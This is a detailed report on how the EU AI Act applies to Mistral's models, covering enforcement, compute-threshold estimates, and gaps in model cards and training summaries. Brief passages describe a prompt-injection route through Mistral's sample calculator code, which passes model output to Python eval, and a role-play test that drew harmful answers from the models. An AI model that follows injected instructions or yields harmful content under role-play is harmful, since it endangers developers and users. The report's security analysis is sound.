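Mistral had reason to sign the Code despite the letter. Once the Commission had ruled out a pause, Mistral would have the same duties whether or not it signed, and signing was the easiest way to meet them. Signatories also got a more lenient first year, in which the AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply if they did not carry out every commitment immediately.

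### Deadlines and fines

The duties apply from 2 August 2025 to models that come onto the market after that date, so Mistral had to meet them as soon as it released Large 3 and Ministral 3 in December 2025. Developers of general-purpose models already on the market, such as the Pixtral models and Medium 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain these models, but if they no longer have some of the information about the training data, they must disclose this and justify it.

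The duties were binding during the first year, but the Commission could not yet punish companies for breaching them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes this as a grace period for companies to work with the AI Office. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models itself, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

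The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, 3 per cent of which is €15 million. Mistral's annual run rate was just over $400 million in February 2026, so its turnover for 2025 was very probably below €500 million and its maximum fine is currently €15 million. If it sustains its target run rate of $1 billion for a year, the maximum will roughly double.

An order to withdraw a model would stop Mistral from selling access to it in the EU and could require the company to take down the weights, but it would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

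### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to make them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the office expected companies to have checked by then whether their models posed systemic risk and to have drafted their documents. Companies whose models posed systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

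Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the EU's requests to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions on the subject.

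Virkkunen would not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. News searches on 6 December 2026 found no report naming Mistral as a recipient.

It is therefore unclear whether Mistral got a request. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some companies because it had been in close contact with them for months, so a company that got no letter could still be under scrutiny. Mistral has published training summaries for its Ministral 3 models, which makes it a less obvious target for the copyright questions, but a missing or incomplete summary for another model could still have prompted a request. A letter with Article 55 questions would suggest that the AI Office regards Mistral as the provider of a model with systemic risk.

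If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it doesn't answer that. In a statement reported on 1 September by Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

The Commission's public follow-up has concentrated on two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several AI labs disclosed security incidents over the summer, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated these as the first real test of the new powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that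 formal investigations of both could begin that month.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The last could matter for Mistral, because a customer that doesn't get the documentation it is owed can now complain directly to the office. But the customer would first have to show that the open-source exemption doesn't cover the model.

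Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call for the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their own models, including how much computing power they used in training. They point out that the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

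## Whether Mistral's largest models count as posing systemic risk

Most of what Mistral must write about a model's safety depends on whether the model is labelled as posing systemic risk. The duties to test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, write a safety framework and send the AI Office a Model Report apply only to models with that label. The label would also remove the open-source exemption that otherwise covers Large 3.

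Whether a model counts as posing systemic risk depends mainly on how much computing power a company used to train it. Mistral's statements about its chips and the size of its models suggest that Large 3 is probably below the legal threshold and Large 4 probably above it, though neither conclusion is secure.

### How a model gets the label

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They are hard to measure directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. That threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ operations above which the Commission treats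 a language model as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Companies do this calculation themselves, and the two weeks they have to notify the Commission can begin before a model is finished. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office expects companies to estimate the total before a large training run, because they plan their computing power in advance, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is over the threshold. If Mistral expected Large 4 to pass the threshold, it should therefore have notified the Commission well before the preview in October 2026. The Act does not make such notifications public.

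*EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how a company can seek an exception by arguing either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but still poses no systemic risk. Mistral could make the first argument more easily than most companies, because its models have usually trailed the best American ones. But Mistral promoted Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity, which would weaken its case because large-scale cyberattacks are among the four risks that every framework under the Code must cover.

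According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the Act's list of factors for this decision, which include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it must give new reasons.

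The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would be the simplest way to settle the status of Mistral's models, but a short search in early December 2026 did not find one. This is only weak evidence that none exists. Protecting trade secrets would be a poor reason to leave out a model that anyone can download, although it might justify leaving out one still in training.

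The AI Office prefers to resolve questions through what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mistral and the AI Office could therefore disagree about a model for months without the public knowing.

### An estimate from the training data

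Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a training run does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule works well when a developer has published all the figures. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta's paper gives the same total, according to *Compute-intensive models*, an online data table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

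The rule counts only active parameters because Large 3 and Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of the network. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses 41 billion for each token, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*.

The European Open Source AI Index found no paper on Large 3 that might give its token count. The headline figures for Large 4 do not include a token count either. But the rule does show how much data each model would have needed to reach the threshold:

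| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Large 2 (July 2024) | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion |
| Large 3 (December 2025) | 41 billion | 40.7 trillion |
| Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 128 billion, if it uses all its parameters for each token | 13.0 trillion |
| Large 4 (October 2026) | 49 billion | 34.0 trillion |

The parameter counts are slightly uncertain. NVIDIA divides Large 3's active parameters into 39 billion for language and 2.5 billion for processing images. Text doesn't pass through the image part, so if the model was trained mostly on text, it would need nearly 43 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. For Large 4, the French AI news site Le Recul (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral's documentation gives 52 billion active parameters, not the 49 billion in the announcement. At the higher count, the model would reach the threshold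 at 32 trillion tokens.

These amounts of data are large but possible. To reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, Large 3 would have needed 2.6 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1. In 2025, however, Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. With that much data, Large 3 would have taken 0.89 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, and Large 4 would have taken 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above it. Mistral said that the training data for Large 4 covered more than 160 languages, which would fit with a very large dataset but does not reveal its size.

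Medium 3.5 may be more likely than Large 3 to count as posing systemic risk, even though it has about a fifth as many parameters. If it uses all of them for every token, training it on less data than Meta used in 2024 would have been enough to pass the threshold.

### An estimate from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

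Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia reached 41 to 42 per cent when it trained its model Nemotron-4 340B on up to 6,144 H100 chips, according to *Compute-intensive models*, so 40 per cent is a reasonable starting point.

Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, 3,000 of them would do about 1.03 × 10²³ operations a day and would take 98 days to reach 10²⁵ operations.

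For Large 4, Mistral used 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. According to Nvidia's specifications, a Blackwell chip can perform about 2,500 trillion operations per second at the same precision, so this cluster would need only about 30 days.

Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number, and going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the peak speed.

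| Precision and utilisation | Large 3: days to reach 10²⁵ | Large 4: days to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% | 195 | 61 |
| 16-bit, 30% | 130 | 41 |
| 16-bit, 40% | 98 | 30 |
| 8-bit, 30% | 65 | 20 |
| 8-bit, 40% | 49 | 15 |

Mixture-of-experts models often have lower utilisation because the chips spend more time passing data to one another, so the rows with 20 or 30 per cent may be more realistic. The table also assumes that every chip worked on the final model the whole time, with no breakdowns or side experiments.

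The length of Mistral's training runs is unknown, but Meta's run for Llama 3.1 gives a rough idea of what is normal. At 40 per cent utilisation, Meta's 16,384 H100 chips would have needed about 68 days. In that time, at the same utilisation and 16-bit precision, Mistral's chips would have done about 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations for Large 3 and 2.2 × 10²⁵ for Large 4.

The estimate of the computing power used to train Large 4 is probably too high. Using all of it to learn from text would have required about 76 trillion tokens, twice as many as Alibaba used. It is more likely that the training run was shorter or hardware utilisation was lower than the estimate assumes. Mistral may also have used some of the time for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked.

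Reinforcement learning also counts towards the threshold. The Act's recitals include all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights. If all 3,800 chips had run at 40 per cent utilisation for those weeks, they would have added 0.69 × 10²⁵ operations, more than two-thirds of the threshold. The real number is probably much lower, because the same data centres were also running the preview and much of this kind of training consists of generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Mistral could hardly exclude these weeks on the ground that the preview had already opened, since the Commission's guidelines treat a company's later work on a model as part of the same model's life cycle.

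Large 4 came out ten months after Large 3. One or two months of full use of Mistral's chips, including the reinforcement learning, would have been enough to pass the threshold, so Large 4 more likely than not passed it. Large 3 would have needed about three to six months at 16-bit precision and an unusually large dataset, so it is more likely to be below the threshold.

### What outsiders have estimated

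Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The list runs to about mid-2025, so it has no entry for Large 3 or Large 4, but it includes two older Mistral models. Epoch estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for the first Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for Large 2, and marks both figures as low-precision.

For the first Mistral Large, Epoch divided the known cost of training by the price Scaleway, a French cloud company, charged for chips. Its estimate for Large 2 is more of a guess, based on the cluster Mistral may have used, the likely increase over the first model and a benchmark score.

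Epoch tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute, using models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵, but the true figure is 0.79 × 10²⁵, so the method would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. An error of 2.2 in either direction would put Large 2 anywhere between 0.97 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵.

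Based on the token rule, Epoch's estimate for Large 2 seems too high, but its conclusion that the model passed the threshold is probably right. To reach Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, Mistral would have had to train Large 2 on about 29 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, which came out the day before. But 13.6 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used, would have been enough to pass the threshold.

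If Large 2 is above the threshold, Mistral has since July 2024 had a model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, and it would have until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. The same would apply to Pixtral Large, which Mistral built on Large 2 and which Enkrypt AI tested in 2025.

### How Mistral labels its models

As of June 2026, Mistral classified both the base and instruct versions of Large 3 on its AI governance hub as a "General Purpose AI Model", a label that doesn't mention systemic risk. If Mistral had notified the Commission, it would presumably use the Act's longer term, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", so it probably considers Large 3 to be below the threshold. That agrees with the estimates above. But the shorter label is also correct for a model that poses systemic risk, since the Act treats such models as a subset of general-purpose models.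 Mistral also gives no checkable compute figure with the label.

A check in early December 2026 did not establish how the hub labels Large 4. A systemic-risk label would mean that Mistral accepts the heavier duties for a model whose weights are already public. The short label would be harder to interpret, because Mistral might have calculated training compute below 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission might have accepted its argument for an exception. Mistral's classification does not bind the Commission.

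### Whether compute is a good measure

Regulators like the compute threshold because a company can estimate before training starts whether a model will exceed it. Capability tests have to wait until the model exists, and a company can influence the results by choosing what to test. Compute is also a useful proxy for capability, as Epoch AI argues, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. Early warning is especially valuable for open-weight models, because the Commission can do little once people have downloaded the weights.

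The main objection is that some very capable models take little computing power to train. DeepSeek, for example, reported training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V3 was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

Training compute is also a poor guide to the risk posed by Mistral's own models. Large 2 took two and a half times as much computation per token as Large 4 because it used all its parameters for every token. If Mistral had trained both on 20 trillion tokens, Large 2 would have been above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and Large 4 below it, at 0.6 × 10²⁵. Yet Large 4 is far more capable and far more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

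A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As training runs grow, more of them pass 10²⁵, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to supervise many models or raise the threshold. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote that the threshold may have been right when it covered a handful of models but might not stay right, because the law is aimed at risks from the most advanced ones. Large 2 is now more than two years old and far behind the most advanced models, but it may still be above the threshold.

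The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the computing-power threshold as posing systemic risk, and lets a company argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such risk. Both corrections require the Commission to judge what a particular model can do, which is the difficult work the threshold was supposed to reduce.

The European Commission said in May 2026 that the threshold was under review. Its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), had published six expert reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶, Mistral would have needed to train Large 4 for about 300 days on all its Blackwell chips to reach it, assuming 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. Almost certainly none of its current models would then be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate Large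 4 if it wanted the stricter duties to apply.

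## Mistral Large 3 and Medium 3.5: the documents published with them

Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025, four months after the EU's documentation duties began to apply to new models. It published an announcement, a model card on Hugging Face, a short documentation page and an entry on its AI governance hub with a downloadable archive. The announcement, card and documentation page contain no safety test results. Medium 3.5 followed in April 2026 with a similar card, but in May its hub page had no archive.

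| Document for Large 3 | Main contents | What concerns safety |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Size, training hardware, benchmarks, ways to run or buy the model | Nothing |
| Hugging Face card (instruct version) | Features, recommended settings, three limitations, sample code | One sentence against violating other people's rights |
| Documentation page | Two-sentence description, size, deprecation date | Nothing |
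| Hub page | Release dates, status, AI Act classification | The classification, which decides whether Mistral must test for severe risks |
| Archive on the hub | Technical documentation, including a section on training data | Privacy, because Mistral trained the model on users' conversations |

### The announcement and the model card

Mistral introduced Large 3 together with the three smaller Ministral 3 models. Most of the announcement covers performance and how to run the models. Mistral reports that on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, Large 3 ranked sixth among open-source models and second among those not built for long reasoning. The announcement has no section on misuse or red-teaming. Near the end, Mistral writes that the future of AI should be built on "transparency, accessibility, and collective progress".

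The announcement links to a research paper that covers only the architecture of the Ministral 3 series. In April 2026 the European Open Source AI Index recorded finding no preprint or peer-reviewed paper on Large 3. Even if the Ministral paper included safety tests, they would reveal little about Large 3, which has almost 50 times as many parameters as the largest Ministral 3 model.

Mistral lists three limitations in the card. Dedicated reasoning models can beat Large 3 at strict reasoning, models optimised for vision can beat it on images, and its size makes it hard to run with limited resources. These would help someone choose a model for a job, but they don't cover whether Large 3 might give false medical advice or help with a cyberattack.

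Mistral's model cards from 2023 warned that the models had no moderation mechanisms. The card for the instruct version of Large 3 has no such warning and does not describe any refusal training, so a developer can't tell from it whether the model will refuse dangerous requests. The role-play test posted on LessWrong is more informative, because it found that Large 3, like Mistral's other models, often gave harmful answers when asked to play a character.

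The card's advice on settings is also about performance. Mistral recommends giving the model only the tools the job requires, to avoid overloading it. Having fewer tools would also limit the damage from a mistake, but Mistral does not mention this.

The sample code contains a security weakness. In one example, the model reads equations from an image on a website and writes an expression for a calculator tool. The tool passes the expression to Python's "eval" function, which runs almost any Python expression, not just arithmetic. If someone hid instructions in the image and the model followed them, the program could run the attacker's command on the developer's computer. Shortcuts like this are common in demonstrations, but the card does not warn developers to remove this one before using the code in a product.

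Apart from the Apache 2.0 licence, the only rule on using Large 3 is a sentence that forbids violating other people's rights, including intellectual property rights. Mistral's more specific usage policy does not cover open-source models such as Large 3. That policy bans, for example, medical advice from unqualified people and false information that undermines elections, and violators risk suspension.

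Neither Large 3's model card nor Medium 3.5's has a section on child safety. In its 2024 pledge with Thorn, Mistral AI said it would "endeavor" to include a child safety section in the information it provides about its models, describing the steps it had taken against misuse. The wording allows Mistral to publish the section elsewhere, such as in the hub's archive, but most people who download a model will look at the card.

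### The AI governance hub

The hub has a page for each model family. In June 2026, the page for Large 3 had a link labelled "Last documentation (zip)" above the list of versions and their classification.

The page did not list the files in the archive, give the date of the latest version or offer earlier ones. Customers who had read the documentation at launch could not tell from the page whether Mistral had changed it since. A check in early December 2026 did not establish the archive's full contents, so the archive may include safety tests that are not in the other documents.

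One passage from the technical documentation is available elsewhere. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a think tank that works on open data, reproduced Mistral's description of the training data a week after the launch. The data consisted of text and images in several languages, from four kinds of source:

- publicly available information from the internet
- non-public datasets licensed from other companies
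- synthetic data that Mistral generated itself
- what users typed into products such as Le Chat and Mistral AI Studio, and what the models answered.

The last item matters for privacy because people may tell a chatbot things they would not publish. The passage does not cover how much of this data Mistral used, whether it removed names or whether users could opt out.

Open Future compared the passage with similar ones from OpenAI and Google and found that none was nearly as detailed as the EU's template for training-data summaries requires. This is a fair criticism of the missing public summary, which the law already required for Large 3, but a weaker one of the technical documentation, a separate document that has no such template and may need only a short account of the data's type and sources. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, later found a summary for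 Large 3 and listed it in *Discovered Public Summaries*.

The hub is also hard to find from the model card, which doesn't link to it. A reader has to open the announcement, scroll to "Next Steps" at the end, follow the link to the hub, find the page for Large 3 and download the archive. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported that, while looking for training summaries, it found the dedicated pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral only by accident, after much manual searching. Mistral posts its summaries on the hub, as the lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) confirms. A link from each Hugging Face card would solve most of this problem.

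### What other organisations could pass on

Nvidia offers Large 3 on its own platform and has written its own card for the model. In the card, Nvidia entered "Undisclosed" for how Mistral collected and labelled the training data and for whether the data was text or images. It made the same entry for the testing data.

"Undisclosed" was not quite accurate, since Mistral's technical documentation included at least the short description. Either Nvidia did not use the documentation or it found the description too vague for the form. The rest of Nvidia's card, including the limitations and sample code, closely follows the one on Hugging Face. Nvidia had worked with Mistral to make the model run efficiently, so if it did not use the hub's documentation, smaller customers may well miss it too.

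Nvidia's card does add benchmark scores as text, whereas Mistral's card shows them as images. The score closest to a safety result is for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The base version of Large 3 answered 23.8 per cent correctly, compared with 15.1 per cent for Medium 3, 19.7 per cent for DeepSeek 3.1 and 26.0 per cent for Kimi K2. At that level of accuracy, people should not rely on the model's memory for facts. The score does not measure how often the model admitted that it didn't know an answer or whether it refuses harmful requests.

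The European Open Source AI Index reached a similar conclusion about Mistral's card, which it described as containing "primarily inference information", meaning instructions for running the model. The index rates openness item by item. An earlier version had 14 items, including training data, weights, training code, scientific papers, the model card and the licence. The index rates model cards on whether a standardised card gives comprehensive insight into the model's architecture, training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The April 2026 entry for Large 3 covers 12 items, omitting software packages and online access.

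None of the index's items specifically requires a safety test. A developer could score well by releasing its data and code without checking whether the model helps people build weapons. A low rating therefore means that Large 3 is hard to study or reproduce, not that it is dangerous.

The index has also made mistakes about Large 3. The model card link in the April entry leads to the card for MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese company's model. The entry also lists no hardware, although Mistral disclosed using 3,000 H200 chips. The earlier entry was worse, dating the release to February 2025, citing the paper and licence page for Mistral 7B, and recording that Large 3 had no model card. The verdict on the card still holds, because anyone can check it against the card itself.

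Andreas Liesenfeld criticised the release more sharply in a comment for the index on launch day, accusing Mistral of "open-washing" for calling a model open-source while keeping its training data secret. He argued that this secrecy makes real performance evaluation and compliance testing impossible. He is right that outsiders can't rule out that the training data included benchmark questions, which would inflate the scores. But they can still test whether a model gives harmful answers, as several teams have done with Mistral's models.

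### The documents for Medium 3.5

Medium 3.5 came out on 29 April 2026 and replaced several models, including those behind Le Chat and the coding agent Vibe. Its card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, covers the model's features, settings and benchmarks, followed by long stretches of code. It reports that the model solved 77.6 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The Decoder noted that in Mistral's own tests the model did well on coding and telecom tasks but was far behind Claude in banking scenarios.

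The card for Medium 3.5 has no safety section and, unlike the card for Large 3, no list of limitations. The word "safety" appears once, in sample settings for Vibe, where it is set to "neutral" without explanation. The same settings include a tool for running commands on a computer. An agent with such a tool can delete files or leak passwords by mistake, so a developer would want to know how often the model does harmful things without being asked. The card also repeats the unsafe calculator code.

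At one point Hugging Face listed 90,921 monthly downloads of Medium 3.5, along with 13 fine-tuned versions and 34 compressed ones. The model card contained no safety results that the makers of these versions could compare with their own. For a refusal rate, they had only outside tests, such as the small one on LessWrong.

NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* gives even less information than its card for Large 3. It lists the training data as text and images but has "Undisclosed" for the data's size, collection and labelling, and for all details of testing and evaluation.

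### The statement about deployers' responsibility

*Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms and policies, quotes Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5 as stating that "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls". Deployers are the organisations that use the model in their products or services.

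Mistral probably did not write this sentence. It does not appear in the Hugging Face card, and ConductAtlas notes that the wording is paraphrased and that it inferred the division of responsibility partly from what such cards usually contain. ConductAtlas seems to have been monitoring Mistral's short documentation page for the model. *EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Classification*, another ConductAtlas record of the same 6 July 2026 snapshot, quotes a two-sentence product description with nothing about deployers.

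Two later records also don't mention a safety duty for deployers. A July change record describes a reordered list of features, with none added or removed, and a September record lists prices, the licence and technical access points.

The sentence fits the view Arthur Mensch expressed in 2023, that application makers are responsible for safe distribution, but a company should not treat the sentence as Mistral's policy in a contract or risk assessment. Nvidia does give advice of this kind on its cards for both models, telling developers to test the model with data from their own use case, check that it meets the requirements of their industry and address unforeseen misuse. This guidance is general, uses the same words on both cards and is not based on any tests of Mistral's models.

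### Whether Medium 3.5 qualifies for the open-source exemption

Mistral AI describes Medium 3.5's licence as a modified MIT licence for commercial and non-commercial use, "with exceptions for companies with large revenue". These exceptions very probably disqualify the model from the AI Act's open-source exemption, because the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that make large companies pay or obtain separate permission.

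Without the exemption, Mistral owes documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, but not to the public. The missing archive is not in itself a breach, because Mistral could send the documents to customers directly.

When these duties begin depends on whether Medium 3.5 is a new model. On the hub, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* lists Medium 3.5 as a "Model Version" in a family that began with Medium 3.0 on 7 May 2025. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline applies to Medium 3.5's documents if it counts as part of Medium 3.0, but if it is a new model, they were due on 29 April 2026.

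The Commission's guidelines give Mistral a reasonable argument, because they treat a company's later work on a model as part of the same model's life cycle. If Mistral started from the weights of Medium 3.0 and trained them further, Medium 3.5 could keep the older date. But Mistral's card describes Medium 3.5 as a "new unified model" and says the part that processes images was trained from scratch. Neither the card nor the hub page states whether the language part was too. If it was, Mistral's argument would be much harder to defend.

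The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, does not list Medium 3.5 among the models with a training summary or among those missing one. It lists Devstral 2, which Medium 3.5 replaced in Vibe, as missing one. The lab may have accepted that the 2027 deadline applies to Medium 3.5, or it may not have assessed the model yet, since it describes its list of missing summaries as preliminary.

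Mistral classifies Medium 3.5 on the hub as an ordinary general-purpose AI model. The card confirms that the model is dense, which means it uses all its parameters for every token, so it may be more likely than Large 3 to have passed the compute threshold for systemic risk. If it were classified as a systemic-risk model, its licence would be irrelevant.

### Which documents the law required

Large 3's Apache 2.0 licence and public weights meet the main conditions of the exemption, which applies only if the model does not pose systemic risk. If the exemption applies, Mistral had no duty to write the technical documentation in the archive and provided it voluntarily. The training summary was compulsory either way.

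| Document | Large 3 | Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement and documentation page | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Public information on using the model, mainly in the card | A condition of the exemption | Voluntary, if the exemption does not apply |
| Technical documentation | Voluntary, if the exemption applies | Compulsory, but not public |
| Public training summary | Compulsory from 2 December 2025 | Compulsory from 29 April 2026 if it is a new model, otherwise from 2 August 2027 |
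| Published safety tests | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The technical documentation for Medium 3.5 has the same two possible deadlines as its training summary. The last row is based on the assumption that neither model poses systemic risk. If either does, Mistral might have to publish a summary of its tests.

The limitations in Large 3's card probably satisfy the exemption's condition on usage information, even though none concerns harm, because the Commission has not said which limitations a developer must list. If Mistral already had a refusal rate or a red-teaming result, it could easily have added it to either card. A business customer that wants these figures has a stronger legal basis for requesting them for Medium 3.5 than for Large 3, because the exemption probably does not cover Medium 3.5.

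## The training-data summaries for Ministral 3

In mid-2025 Mistral's policy was still not to disclose anything about its training datasets. It now has a public summary of training content for each of its three Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and were released alongside Large 3 on 2 December 2025. This is the clearest change in its documentation since the AI Act's duties began to apply.

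After the release, Mistral AI kept its old policy on its help page. In May and June 2026 it still wrote there, "We do not disclose the datasets used to train our models", explaining that this protected its intellectual property and helped it maintain the quality of its models. A company can publish a summary and still keep its datasets private, but a novelist who wanted to know whether Mistral had used her books would not have learned from the page that the law requires a summary.

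### Mistral's answers for the 8B model

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form for these summaries. The Commission wants enough detail for copyright holders and people whose personal data a company has collected to exercise their rights, but it does not require a list of every work. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for the 8B model is five pages long and covers the base, instruct and reasoning versions.

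| Field | What the Commission asks for | What Mistral wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Number of images | One of three ranges | 1 million to 1 billion |
| Languages | The languages covered, especially official EU languages | Multilingual, with broad representation of official EU languages |
| Large public datasets | Name and link for each | Common Crawl, without a link |
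| Commercially licensed data | Yes or no | "Other" |
| Crawler names | Names or identifiers | "NA" |
| Period of crawling | First and last month | Up to July 2025 |
| Websites crawled | The top 10 per cent of domain names | Types of website |
| User data | The products it came from | No product named |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, with links to their summaries | Small 3.1, Medium 3 and unnamed internal models, without links |
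| Copyright opt-outs | The measures taken and the opt-out systems respected | Contracts with suppliers, and crawlers that follow robots.txt |
| Illegal content | A general description of the measures | Blacklists, filters and safety classifiers |

Mistral gave the size of its data in the ranges the form requires, but these are very wide. The range for images runs from 1 million to 1 billion, and the top range for text has no upper limit. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on one pass through 10 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion). That is far below the threshold for systemic risk, which the model would reach only after more than 200 trillion tokens. For Large 3, the same text range would not show whether the model had reached the threshold, because it would do so at about 41 trillion tokens.

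Mistral lists Small 3.1, released in March 2025, as a model that the 8B model depends on. When a company bases several models on an older one, the Commission lets their summaries cover only the new training data if they link to the older model's summary. Small 3.1 does not need a summary until August 2027. Mistral doesn't specify whether its answers for the 8B model cover the data used to train Small 3.1, so the 8B model may have learned partly from data that Mistral has yet to describe.

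### Public datasets and crawled websites

Common Crawl, the only dataset Mistral names, is a free archive of web pages. The Commission requires companies to name every public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of their public data of the same type, such as text. Mistral wrote that its datasets "include Common Crawl" and described the rest as general reference works, academic and technical material, and government or legal documents. Readers cannot tell from this description whether any of the other datasets exceeded the 3 per cent threshold.

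Common Crawl also publishes new versions as it collects more pages. The AI Accountability Lab, which tracks these summaries, pointed out that without the version number nobody can look up which pages a company had access to. Most of the providers it assessed had left out the number.

The most serious omission concerns the websites Mistral crawled itself. The Commission asks for domain names, ranked by how much content the company took from each. A company that crawled 100,000 domains would have to list 10,000 of them, or 1,000 if it were small or medium-sized. Mistral is probably too large for the lighter rule, but it didn't meet that one either. It instead described "general-knowledge websites", academic and technical repositories, and government or legal sites such as patent portals.

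A newspaper can't tell from this whether Mistral collected its articles. The Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain that is not on the list. Mistral does not mention such a service in the summary, and the only contact detail it gives is its postal address in Paris.

MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the domain list soon after the form came out. By August 2026, the lab had not found any provider, including Mistral, that listed its websites. A company unsure about the scope could still have published a partial list.

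### Licensed, private and user data

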